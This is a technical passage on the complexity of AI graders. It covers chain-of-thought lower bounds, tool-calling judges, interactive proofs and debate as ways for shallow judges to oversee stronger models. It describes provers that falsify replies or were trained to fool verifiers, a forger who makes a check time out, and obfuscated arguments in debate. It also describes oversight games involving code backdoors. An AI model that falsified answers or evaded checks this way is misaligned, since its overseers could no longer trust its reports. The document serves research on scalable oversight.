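The simplest chain for permutation tracking has one token per instruction. A network with enough layers for three rounds of pairing could write the order only after every eighth instruction, which would shorten a chain of 1,000 tokens to 125. Each extra round would halve the chain again, but with a fixed number of layers its length would still grow in proportion to n. Hard-attention transformers, whose heads each copy a single position, cannot avoid this growth. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that they need a chain at least proportional to n for every regular language outside AC0. This includes permutation tracking, since anything that tracks permutations can compute parity.

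The proof resembles the proof that parity is not in AC0. For parity, fixing some of the input bits can make the attention heads attend to those bits, so that each vector computed from the input depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Suppose 1,000 bits are free, the chain has 50 tokens, and setting ten more bits can always determine a token. Then setting at most 500 bits determines the whole chain and the verdict. Flipping any one of the remaining bits changes the parity but not the verdict, so the verdict is wrong for some inputs.

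Finding a median and computing the middle digit of a product also need chains whose length grows linearly with the input under hard attention, although both problems are in TC0. Amiri and colleagues trained softmax transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that listed the parity of longer and longer parts of the string. The networks still succeeded when the chains included only every second or third step, but failed when the chains were much shorter.

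*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much information can cross an arbitrary cut in the text. At each step, only a few bits of summary and a few tokens picked out by attention can cross. In this model, majority needs a number of tokens linear in the input length, because a count of the ones so far takes more than a few bits. Parity needs no chain of thought, since one bit can carry the parity of everything before the cut. By the same reasoning, seven bits are enough for permutation tracking.

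The two models therefore give different results for parity. Neither describes a softmax transformer with about log n bits of precision, which can compute majority in one layer. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such a transformer could learn to solve the problems they study with far fewer than n tokens.

Current models write more on longer inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly linearly with input length on majority, graph reachability and finding three numbers with a given sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers set the token budget too low. These results show how the models work through such problems, but a better-trained model might need less text.

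### Do graders run out of operations?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models cannot verify tasks that take more operations than the models perform. They estimate that a pass over N tokens takes about N²d operations, where d is the number of entries in each vector. In their measurements, Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, however hard the question was. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need more time than any such bound allows. They conclude that a model will fail at tasks whose running time grows like n³ or faster, and that a second model cannot reliably check the result.

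A fixed network can do only a limited amount of work in a single pass, but a grader that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, so its total work grows with the length of the reasoning and has no fixed limit. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add about 6.4 trillion operations, nearly 60 times as many as reading the prompt takes.

Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and give two reasons to doubt it. One is that a single pass still produces each reasoning step, and a step might be too hard for one pass. A badly chosen step can be too hard, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction breaks every polynomial-time program into steps that one pass can perform.

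Their other reason, that token budgets are too small for many tasks, is much stronger. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, far more than fit in a window of 100,000 tokens. However, this limit comes from the budget rather than from how the model computes.

The examples also conflate problem size with prompt length. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt must contain 2n² numbers. For 100-by-100 matrices that is 20,000 numbers, so attention compares up to 400 million pairs of positions, while the school method needs only a million multiplications. A task that takes n³ operations can therefore fit well within N² operations, where N is the prompt length, contrary to the paper's theorem.

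Checking a matrix product can also take less computation than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that we can check a product by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same random vector of zeros and ones and comparing the results. For these matrices, the check takes about 30,000 multiplications and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating the check with new random vectors makes the chance of missing an error as small as we like.

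Another example from Tomlinson and colleagues is the claim that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10¹⁷ possible routes, but a standard method that builds up the shortest path through each subset of the cities takes only about 400 million steps, and nobody has proved that much faster methods are impossible. As they point out, proofs that a specific problem needs more than linear time are virtually nonexistent.

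If P differs from NP, no chain of polynomial length can settle all claims of this kind. The same limit applies to every ordinary program, so it isn't specific to language models. But 400 million steps would be far too many to write out at one token per step, and a grader would do better to run a program.

Counting operations also does not account for the limit on depth. That limit probably prevents a single pass from tracking permutations at every length, even though the task takes little computation in total.

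### Errors in a long chain

The theorems assume that every token is correct. Suppose instead that a chain contains 1,000 orders, that each is right with probability 99.9% if the one before it is right, and that errors are independent. As with 1,000 tests on a certificate, the chance that all the orders are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance rises to about 90% if the accuracy per order is 99.99%, and to about 99% if it is 99.999%.

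In permutation tracking, applying the correct instruction to a wrong order always gives another wrong order, so an error persists unless a second error happens to undo it. In other tasks, some errors don't affect the answer. For example, if a grader is checking whether a list contains a forbidden word, it can misread one harmless word as another and still answer correctly.

These errors make the grader reject right claims much more often than they make it accept wrong ones. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the grader accepts a right claim only 37% of the time. It accepts a wrong claim only if its mistakes happen to lead to the claimed order, which occurs about 0.5% of the time if the mistakes spread evenly over the 119 wrong orders.

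Taking a majority vote over the grader's verdicts makes this worse. Each chain rejects a correct claim with probability 63%, so adding chains makes the majority more likely to reject it. Voting on the final orders works much better. Among 20 independent chains, about seven end in the right order, while any particular wrong order appears only 0.1 times on average. The grader should therefore pick the most common final order and then compare it with the claim.

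Rechecking takes fewer tokens. A finished chain is a certificate, and one pass can compare all its neighbouring orders in parallel. Starting again after every failed chain would take about 2.7 attempts on average, or about 2,700 tokens. If the grader instead checks each block of 100 orders and rewrites only the blocks that fail, it needs about 1,105 tokens on average, because 90% of the blocks are right the first time. These figures assume that the checks are always correct. In practice, missed errors would stay in the chain, and false alarms would use extra tokens.

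Writing every order three times and continuing from the majority triples the length but raises the chance of a correct chain from 37% to 99.7%. All of these methods depend on errors being independent. If the grader misreads "move the last object to the front" the same way every time, the repetitions will all contain the same wrong order, and a check by the same network may accept it. A model that reads its first attempt before making the second may also copy the first.

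### Graders that answer at once and graders that reason first

In 2024 Lunjun Zhang and colleagues compared graders that score a proposed solution straight away with graders that write an assessment before judging whether the solution is correct. The graders that reasoned first were better at choosing among candidate solutions to mathematical word problems and symbolic puzzles. This fits the theory, but written assessments also give a model more information during training, so the extra depth may not explain the whole difference.

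Li and colleagues separated these two effects in small transformers trained to combine permutations of five objects. One group learned only from final answers. A second group was also trained to produce the intermediate orders, but could not read them back. A third group wrote the orders one at a time and read them back. Only the third group solved the task well, so the extra information in training was not enough by itself. Models that did not read the orders back were mostly around 20% accurate, which is no better than guessing which of the five objects is in a given place.

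He and colleagues tested four-layer networks that had already learned to use chains. With the chains, the networks tracked the 60 rearrangements in the restricted version perfectly at every length tested, from 8 to 128 steps. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to one in 60, the guessing rate. Networks trained to write fewer orders than there were instructions did not solve the task.

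They also tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop probably overstates how much reasoning helps, because models trained to reason at length may be worse at answering directly than models trained to do so.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. The final pass only has to find the answer in the written text, and it can do that with the sentences in any order. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

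These models were solving problems, and graders may depend less on writing out their reasoning. In permutation tracking the difference is small, because checking a final order is about as hard as finding it. But when a mathematical solution shows its steps, much of the serial work is already written down, and the grader needs to write only what the solution left out.

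## Graders that call tools

A grader that can run programs doesn't have to carry out a long computation itself. It writes a program, an outside tool runs it, and the grader reads the result before giving its verdict. For the permutation-tracking check, four lines of Python are enough:

```
row = "ABCDE"
for p in instructions:
    row = "".join(row[i] for i in p)
print(row == claim)
```

Each p lists the positions the objects come from, numbered from zero, so "swap the first two" is (1, 0, 2, 3, 4). The program is the same regardless of the number of instructions.

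### One call is enough for P

Complexity theorists model such a tool as an oracle, a device that answers questions of one kind correctly in a single step. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also send the oracle questions, called queries. A circuit can do the same with an oracle gate, which takes the bits of a query as input and outputs the bits of the reply. The gate adds only one to the circuit's depth, however hard the question is.

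In a grader, the layers before the tool call produce the query, the tool acts as the oracle gate, and the layers after the call turn the reply into a verdict. A language model writes the query token by token, not all at once as a circuit does, and could use the extra passes for reasoning, but the main result doesn't rely on those passes.

If the oracle evaluates any circuit it receives, a constant-depth grader can decide every problem in P with one call. As the discussion of advice showed, a polynomial-time program corresponds to a circuit laid out as a grid, in which the same small group of gates computes every cell. The query describes this circuit and gives the input bits for its top row. The wiring depends only on the length of the input, so every bit of the query is either a constant or a copy of an input bit. An AC0 circuit can therefore write the query, and the grader returns the oracle's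 reply as its verdict.

When the tool is a program interpreter, the query is even simpler and consists of a fixed program, the input and a step limit. The limit matters because an oracle that could run programs forever and report the outcome would solve the halting problem. If the limit is polynomial, an ordinary program can simulate both the grader and the tool, so the two together decide exactly the problems in P.

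Like written reasoning, a tool call lets a grader solve more problems even if TC0 equals P, because some problems in P take more computation than a single pass performs.

Copying the input into the query can be the step most likely to fail, because small errors add up over a long list, as they do in a long chain of thought. If the tool can read the original list from a file, the grader only has to write the four lines.

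### Calls sent together and calls in sequence

A grader can send all its queries at once or choose each query after reading the previous reply. In a circuit, queries sent together are oracle gates side by side, while a query that depends on an earlier reply needs a gate in a later layer. A constant-depth circuit can therefore make only a constant number of queries in sequence. A grader that runs a new pass after each reply doesn't have this limit.

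If the tool is an interpreter, a grader can in principle replace a sequence of calls with one, because a single program can do the first computation, use its result to choose the second, and run that too. This doesn't work in practice if the grader has to use its own judgement between the computations, for example to decide what an error message means.

The difference matters more for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment satisfies a formula. Suppose the claim is that the largest group of mutual friends among 1,024 people has an even number of members. The grader can use the solver to check, for every k from 1 to 1,024, whether there is a group of at least k mutual friends. The number of "yes" replies is the size of the largest group. The grader can instead halve the range of possible sizes with each call, which takes ten calls in sequence.

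Parallel calls can always replace a short sequence of yes-or-no calls. A sequence of ten calls has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible queries, because each query depends only on the replies before it. The grader can send all 1,023 at once and then follow the path that the replies determine.

Complexity theorists believe that parallel calls cannot in general replace a long sequence of calls in which each query depends on earlier answers, but nobody has proved it. Suppose a grader must check a claim about a formula's first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. It uses the tool to check whether the formula can be satisfied with the first variable false, sets that variable to false if so and true if not, and moves on to the next. With 1,000 variables this takes 1,000 calls, and there are far too many possible queries to send them all in parallel.

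*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies long sequences of very simple calls. The model in the paper has a fixed number of memory bits. After reading the input, it repeatedly issues a command and receives a reply. If the tool is a tape of unlimited length, and each command only reads a cell, writes a cell or moves one place, the model can simulate any Turing machine. Each simulated step takes a few calls, so a run of a million steps takes millions of calls, while an interpreter would need one call for the whole run.

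A tool with finite memory adds almost nothing to a recurrent network, because the network could store the tool's state itself. For example, a tool that tracks the order of five objects has 120 states, which the network could store in about seven extra bits. The same tool would help a one-pass transformer much more, since the transformer has room for seven bits but probably lacks the depth to compute them.

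The result requires the tool to process its input with finite memory as well. Zubić and colleagues point out that if the tool could set its state with an arbitrary computation on the whole input, one bit of memory would be enough to decide any language.

### SAT solvers and proof checkers

A grader that can call a SAT solver as an oracle can decide problems outside P, unless P equals NP. The grid used to prove the Cook-Levin theorem turns any problem in NP into a formula, and the translation is again local enough for an AC0 circuit to compute. The grader could therefore use one call to check whether no 300 people in a network are all friends with each other, a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate that always works.

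Real solvers, unlike oracles, have to search for an answer. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which tries values for the variables and records the cause of each contradiction as a new clause. This works well on many industrial problems, but the solver in effect builds a resolution refutation, so Haken's lower bound for the pigeonhole principle applies to it too.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives graders no better tool. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (October 2026), Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the version of the algorithm with the announced running time tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm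 will ever beat CDCL in practice.

A grader that calls Lean must send a proof along with the statement, while one that calls a SAT solver needs to send only the statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that a small kernel of about two thousand lines rechecks the finished proof, so the proof can come from an untrusted model. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but a statement whose proof is rejected may still be true.

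Translating a claim into Lean can also be much harder than the copying in the main result. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a short proof about BPP whose probabilistic core Claude could formalize without much trouble. The difficult part was showing that a program can combine some bit strings in polynomial time, a step he had thought too obvious to mention. By the time he published the post, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of its own result on logarithmic-space programs, so AI may already be overcoming this difficulty.

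### What the oracle model leaves out

An oracle answers the question it receives, which may not be the question the grader meant to ask. Szeider also compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the theorem it was meant to express. He found it a correct statement of the intended result, but with a weaker running time that is still less than exponential. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the two bounds, where n is the number of variables:

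- paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)
- Lean: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but the two differ greatly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constants ignored, the paper's exponent stays below n once n exceeds 65,536, while the Lean theorem's exponent does so only once n exceeds 2^65,536. Lean cannot detect this difference because the paper is not part of its input. Anthropic, which published its own refutation with a Lean proof, acknowledges that no machine compares its formal statement with its paper. According to Novaknown, AI models made that comparison.

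The gap is wider if the grader has to judge a written proof rather than a theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A grader that relied on Lean's result would have accepted the wrong argument.

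They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses five. The main theorem still holds, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but that proof doesn't certify every step of the written one. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their result applies to a method that must resolve every possible ambiguity, so people can still translate a particular theorem correctly.

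One precaution is to settle the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Rute (2025) describes Lean tools that compare a submitted proof with a "challenge file", which contains the theorem without its proof. This stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead, but the challenge file may misstate the problem.

Tools can also fail to return an answer. A SAT solver that reaches its time limit has not determined whether the formula can be satisfied. If the grader treats a timeout as a rejection, it will turn down some correct answers to hard problems. If it treats a timeout as acceptance, a forger can get a wrong answer accepted by making the check too slow to finish.

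A tool's correct reply doesn't help if the grader misreads it. When a SAT solver returns an assignment, the grader can guard against this by checking the assignment against each clause, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

### Reward models with seven tools

Experiments on tool-using graders show how much of this theoretical power graders can gain through training. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) built an early example, Themis, from Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Themis can call a tool and use its output before writing a rationale and scoring the answer. Its seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and a search engine. The researchers trained it on 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and tested how often it scored the good answer higher.

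Across 1,469 test questions, accuracy rose from 75.6% for an ordinary reward model to 93.3% for Themis. Accuracy improved most on translation, from 33.7% to 90.9%. It rose from 83.5% to 100% on weather questions and from 81.3% to 99.3% on questions that needed several tools. Accuracy on Wikipedia questions barely changed, from 92.6% to 93.3%, and accuracy on Google Search questions fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. The researchers attribute this drop to training data that mixed overlapping sources. With training only on search questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.1%.

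The theorem does not account for all of these gains. A weather service supplies a fact that the grader could not have computed with any number of layers. Themis also learned from written rationales, which the ordinary reward model did not have. Before further training, Themis was right on only 55% of 150 pairs from a different dataset.

Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis used its tools' replies. They took questions it had judged correctly and altered the reply, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the good answer became the bad one. Accuracy fell only slightly, so Themis was following the tool. It would presumably follow a mistaken tool just as closely.

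### Training a judge to write code

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can run Python up to three times before giving its verdict. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 comparisons between responses. A correct verdict earned full reward only if the code ran without errors and the output had the right format. Otherwise, it earned a tenth of the full reward. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge also had to avoid calling the tool to earn full reward.

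The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge built on Qwen3-8B picked the right response. The last column is for the version trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Task | No tool | Tool, no extra training | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
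| short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Access to Python gave almost no benefit on average before the model was trained to use it. When the untrained model scored responses one at a time on IFBench, another test of instruction following, the tool cut its accuracy from 55.9% to 27.1%. Faulty code was part of the problem, and training reduced the syntax error rate from 4.95% to 1.20%. With Python, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, gained 3.2 points on the table's average without extra training but lost 3.3 points on RewardBench, a more general test.

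Training accounts for some of TIR-Judge's improvement. RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons only in text, reached 91.2% on the mathematics pairs but 53.0% on IFEval, so the tool probably matters most for checkable instructions. Xu and colleagues tested the tool's effect more directly by training a second judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge with the tool did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. The tool helped little on the science questions. When TIR-Judge scored responses separately, its accuracy on those questions was 53.2%, below the original model's 56.5%.

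One of the IFEval examples asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 in one response and 60 in the other, and found that the second was not entirely in capitals, so it correctly chose the first. The original model counted by writing out its reasoning, arrived at 23 and 20, and chose the second. The tool helped by counting accurately. Counting letters is in TC0, so the original model's errors were not due to a lack of depth.

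## Shallow judges questioning stronger models

The oracle model assumes that every reply from a tool is true. A grader that questions another language model can't assume this, because the other model may be mistaken, or its developers may have trained it to get answers accepted whether or not they are right. The grader can still use the other model if its questions are designed to expose false replies.

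### Disguised questions

Suppose a one-pass grader uses a stronger model to track a list of 1,000 permutations. To disguise the list, the grader first draws 1,000 random permutations, R1 to R1000. It replaces the first permutation in the list with a single permutation that has the same effect as the original followed by R1. The second replacement has the effect of undoing R1, applying the original second permutation and then applying R2, and so on. R1 to R999 cancel, so the disguised list has the effect of the original list followed by R1000. The model reports the final order the disguised list produces, and the grader undoes R1000 to get the real final order.

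Each disguised instruction depends on at most three rearrangements, so lookup tables can produce all 1,000 at once. Whatever the original instructions were, every possible disguised list is equally likely. The model therefore can't distinguish the real list from a dummy list of 1,000 "do nothing" instructions disguised the same way. The grader sends one of each, choosing at random which goes first, and checks the dummy reply against the right answer, which is known in advance. If the model falsifies one reply, half the time it is the dummy's, and the grader detects it. If the model falsifies both, the grader always detects it. The grader sends 20 such pairs and accepts only if all the dummy replies are right and all the real ones agree. A wrong order then gets through only if the model falsifies all 20 real replies and no dummy replies, and the chance of this is less than one in a million.

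Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, in *From Secrecy to Soundness*, use disguises of this kind to check any NC1-complete problem with constant-depth circuits of two-input gates, a class called NC0. The circuit sends a constant number of questions, all at once. It can also correct honest mistakes. A model that gets a third of random lists wrong has a two-thirds chance of answering each disguised copy correctly, however hard the original list is for it. The grader can then take the most common result.

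In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (2007), Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues had already found checkers provably shallower than the best possible program for the same task. For permutation tracking, the depth gap doesn't depend on any conjecture about TC0, because an NC0 circuit can't even compute the AND of n bits.

With questioning, the grader reads 7 bits per reply instead of a 7,000-bit certificate that lists the intermediate orders. But it must write out the disguised lists, and it needs random bits, which a one-pass network must receive as part of its input.

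### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a verifier, which has random bits and limited computing power, and a prover, which may have unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, some prover must make the verifier accept. If the claim is false, the verifier must reject with probability at least one half, whatever the prover does. A certificate is the special case in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier uses no random bits.

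Conversation helps because the prover has to commit to each reply before it learns the next question. Take the claim that "x or y" has exactly three satisfying assignments. The polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that its values on the four assignments add up to 3. The proof has three steps:

1. The prover sends p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which simplifies to x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
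2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, for which x + 1 is 6. The prover sends p(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, and they add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and computes p(5, 7) itself. The result is −23, the same as 5 − 4 × 7.

To claim four assignments instead, the prover would have to start with a false line such as 2x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random x. Here it gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover needs another false line in step 2. The calculation in step 3 then exposes that line, unless the line happens to give the right value.

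More variables require more rounds, and the verifier calculates modulo a large prime to keep the numbers small. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan used this method for counting problems, and Shamir extended it to everything in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cannot handle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation.

The verifier's questions in this example are random numbers, which take no computation to produce. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that any interactive proof can take this form with about two extra rounds. The verdict is then a polynomial-time calculation on the finished conversation, and the prover can attach the full grid of that calculation as a certificate. An AC0 circuit, and therefore a grader with suitable weights, can check it all in one pass. But something outside the network has to reveal the random numbers one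 at a time, because a prover that knew the 5 in advance could choose a false line that gives the right value at 5.

*Verifying and Decoding in Constant Depth*, by Goldwasser, Gutfreund, Healy, Kaufman and Rothblum (2007), proves a stronger result. Any interactive proof can be converted into one with a constant number of extra rounds, in which an NC0 circuit acts as the verifier in each round. The same holds for proofs with several provers. NC0 verifiers can therefore check every problem in PSPACE, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum also note in *Delegating Computation* (2017). Beyersdorff and colleagues showed that without interaction, NC0 circuits can't handle even some very easy problems.

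An NC0 verifier always has some fixed chance of accepting a false claim, because its verdict depends on a constant number of bits and a dishonest prover can guess the random ones. A threshold circuit can make this chance arbitrarily small by running many copies of the proof and combining the results with one AND gate.

The prover may need far more computation than any real model has. For a formula with 50 variables, the obvious way to produce the first polynomial adds up about 560 trillion terms for each value of the first variable. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this computation for claims about shallow computations. If uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth d can decide the problem, as they can for graph connectivity, the honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the length of the conversation in bits is about d times a power of log n. Their verifier still takes slightly more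 than linear time in n.

### Two debaters and a formula

A judge can also listen to two models that argue for opposite verdicts. Consider the claim that this formula is true:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Alice argues that it is true and chooses x and z, while Bob argues that it is false and chooses y. They choose in the order of the quantifiers, and Alice wins if the part after the colon is true for the values they chose.

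Alice should set x to true, which satisfies the first bracket. Once Bob has chosen y, she sets z to the opposite value, which satisfies the other two. If she had set x to false, Bob could have won by setting y to false. The order of play also matters, because if Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her value and make one of the last two brackets false.

The judge can substitute the three values into the formula and evaluate an AND of ORs without computing the strategy, and an AC0 circuit can do this for any number of variables. For more deeply nested formulas, Alice's last move must also list the value of every part of the formula, so that the judge can check all the parts at once.

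Every problem in PSPACE translates into such a game, and the translation is simple enough for an AC0 circuit. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. The formula game shows that a constant-depth judge is enough. Once a judge gets outside help, even from a source it can't trust, the difference between constant depth and polynomial time disappears:

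| Help for the judge | Constant-depth judge | Polynomial-time judge |
|---|---|---|
| none | at most TC0 | P |
| a certificate | NP | NP |
| conversation with one prover | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| debate between two models | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| several provers that can't confer | NEXP | NEXP |

Debate can settle claims about computations too long for anyone to write down. Suppose Alice claims to know the contents of a program's memory after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. She states the contents at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. If her claim is false, at least one half is false too. Each round halves the disputed part of the computation, so after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

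### Judges that read a few bits

In a debate about 1,000 permutations, Alice can list all the intermediate orders, and Bob can name the step he thinks is wrong using 10 bits. The judge reads those bits and the orders before and after that step, which is only 24 bits of the debate, plus one instruction. For a circuit with a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads three more bits for the gate's inputs and output.

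*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, meaning PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string. It counts these bits because human attention is one of the most expensive parts of supervising AI.

The judge can read even less if it uses random bits. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. *Random Debators and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (1993) gives the exact form of their theorem, which is that a problem is in PSPACE if and only if it has a debate in which the judge uses about log n random bits and reads a constant number of bits. As with the PCP theorem, the debaters must write in a format that spreads errors widely.

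Later work made the debate itself shorter. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* takes an ordinary debate defined by a circuit of size s and gives a version about s bits long in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. In Kol and Raz's *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, using more rounds shortens the debate. For a circuit of depth 10,000, a one-round debate takes about 10,000 bits and a two-round debate takes about 100, each multiplied by a power of log s. Their judge must also be able to look up one random value in an encoded version of the input.

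*The complexity of debate checking* reports that judges with a fixed amount of memory can check debates for all of PSPACE if they have enough random bits. If one debater can hide part of its messages from the other, these judges can check debates for every problem solvable in exponential time.

### When the honest side can't find the error

All the debate theorems assume that the honest debater finds the right moves. In the formula game, finding the best first move can be as hard as solving the whole problem, and with 100 variables the obvious method examines 2¹⁰⁰ plays. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a related problem, obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long, flawed argument without knowing where the error is, and the honest debater may be unable to find it.

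Suppose N is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and Alice claims that no number from 2 to √N divides it. Bob can quickly prove that N has a factor, because fast primality tests don't need to find one. But if Alice splits the range in two and asks which half contains the factor, he doesn't know. If he picks the wrong half, he is disputing a true statement and will lose. The debate takes about 1,000 rounds, so if he guesses, he will almost certainly pick the wrong half at some point. Permutation tracking doesn't have this problem, because Bob can follow the list himself and find the first wrong order.

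Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) answered part of the objection in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their debaters argue about how an agreed procedure runs, so the dishonest side can't choose how to split up the question. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more, and the judge checks only a few steps. In the factoring example, the procedure could be a fast primality test, and Bob would win easily. The guarantee requires a procedure of polynomial length whose steps the judge can check. If those steps include human judgements that vary at random, small changes in their probabilities must also have little effect on the outcome. Many questions people would want to ask a stronger model have no agreed procedure.

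*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which a prover divides a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be biased, and no longer has to locate an error. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

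This protocol needs a stability assumption, namely that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the main one. The factoring argument violates this assumption. If Alice splits the range into a million parts, changing each part's probability by one in a million can make the difference between "no factor" and "one factor somewhere". Long deductions often violate it too, since one false step invalidates them. The protocol therefore helps most when many partly independent reasons support a claim.

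### Experiments with weak judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, so the judges gained information as well as arguments.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on the other tasks, including mathematics and logic, where debate could help only by adding reasoning. This weakly supports the idea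 that debate makes up for a judge's lack of depth, though the models are now old.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the provers as well as the judge in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small verifier learned to grade solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, while a larger model learned to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the solutions meant to be correct became more accurate. The researchers also found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to check. However, the verifier learned from problems with known answers, and a weak judge would be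 most useful when the answers are unknown.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. It rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points weaker normally wins about 9% of the time. It estimated that oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, which involved hidden roles, backdoors in code and a simulated war. Debate helped the weaker side much more than the other games did, but its success rate was still far from the certainty that the theorems give under optimal play.

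## What training finds: shortcuts and failure on longer inputs

The theorems about debate and questioning assume that the judge always gets its own part of the check right, however small that part is. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it only pushes the judge's weights towards right answers on the training examples, which many different rules can produce. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training inputs without carrying out the intended computation, so it may fail on other inputs.

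### Parity by counting

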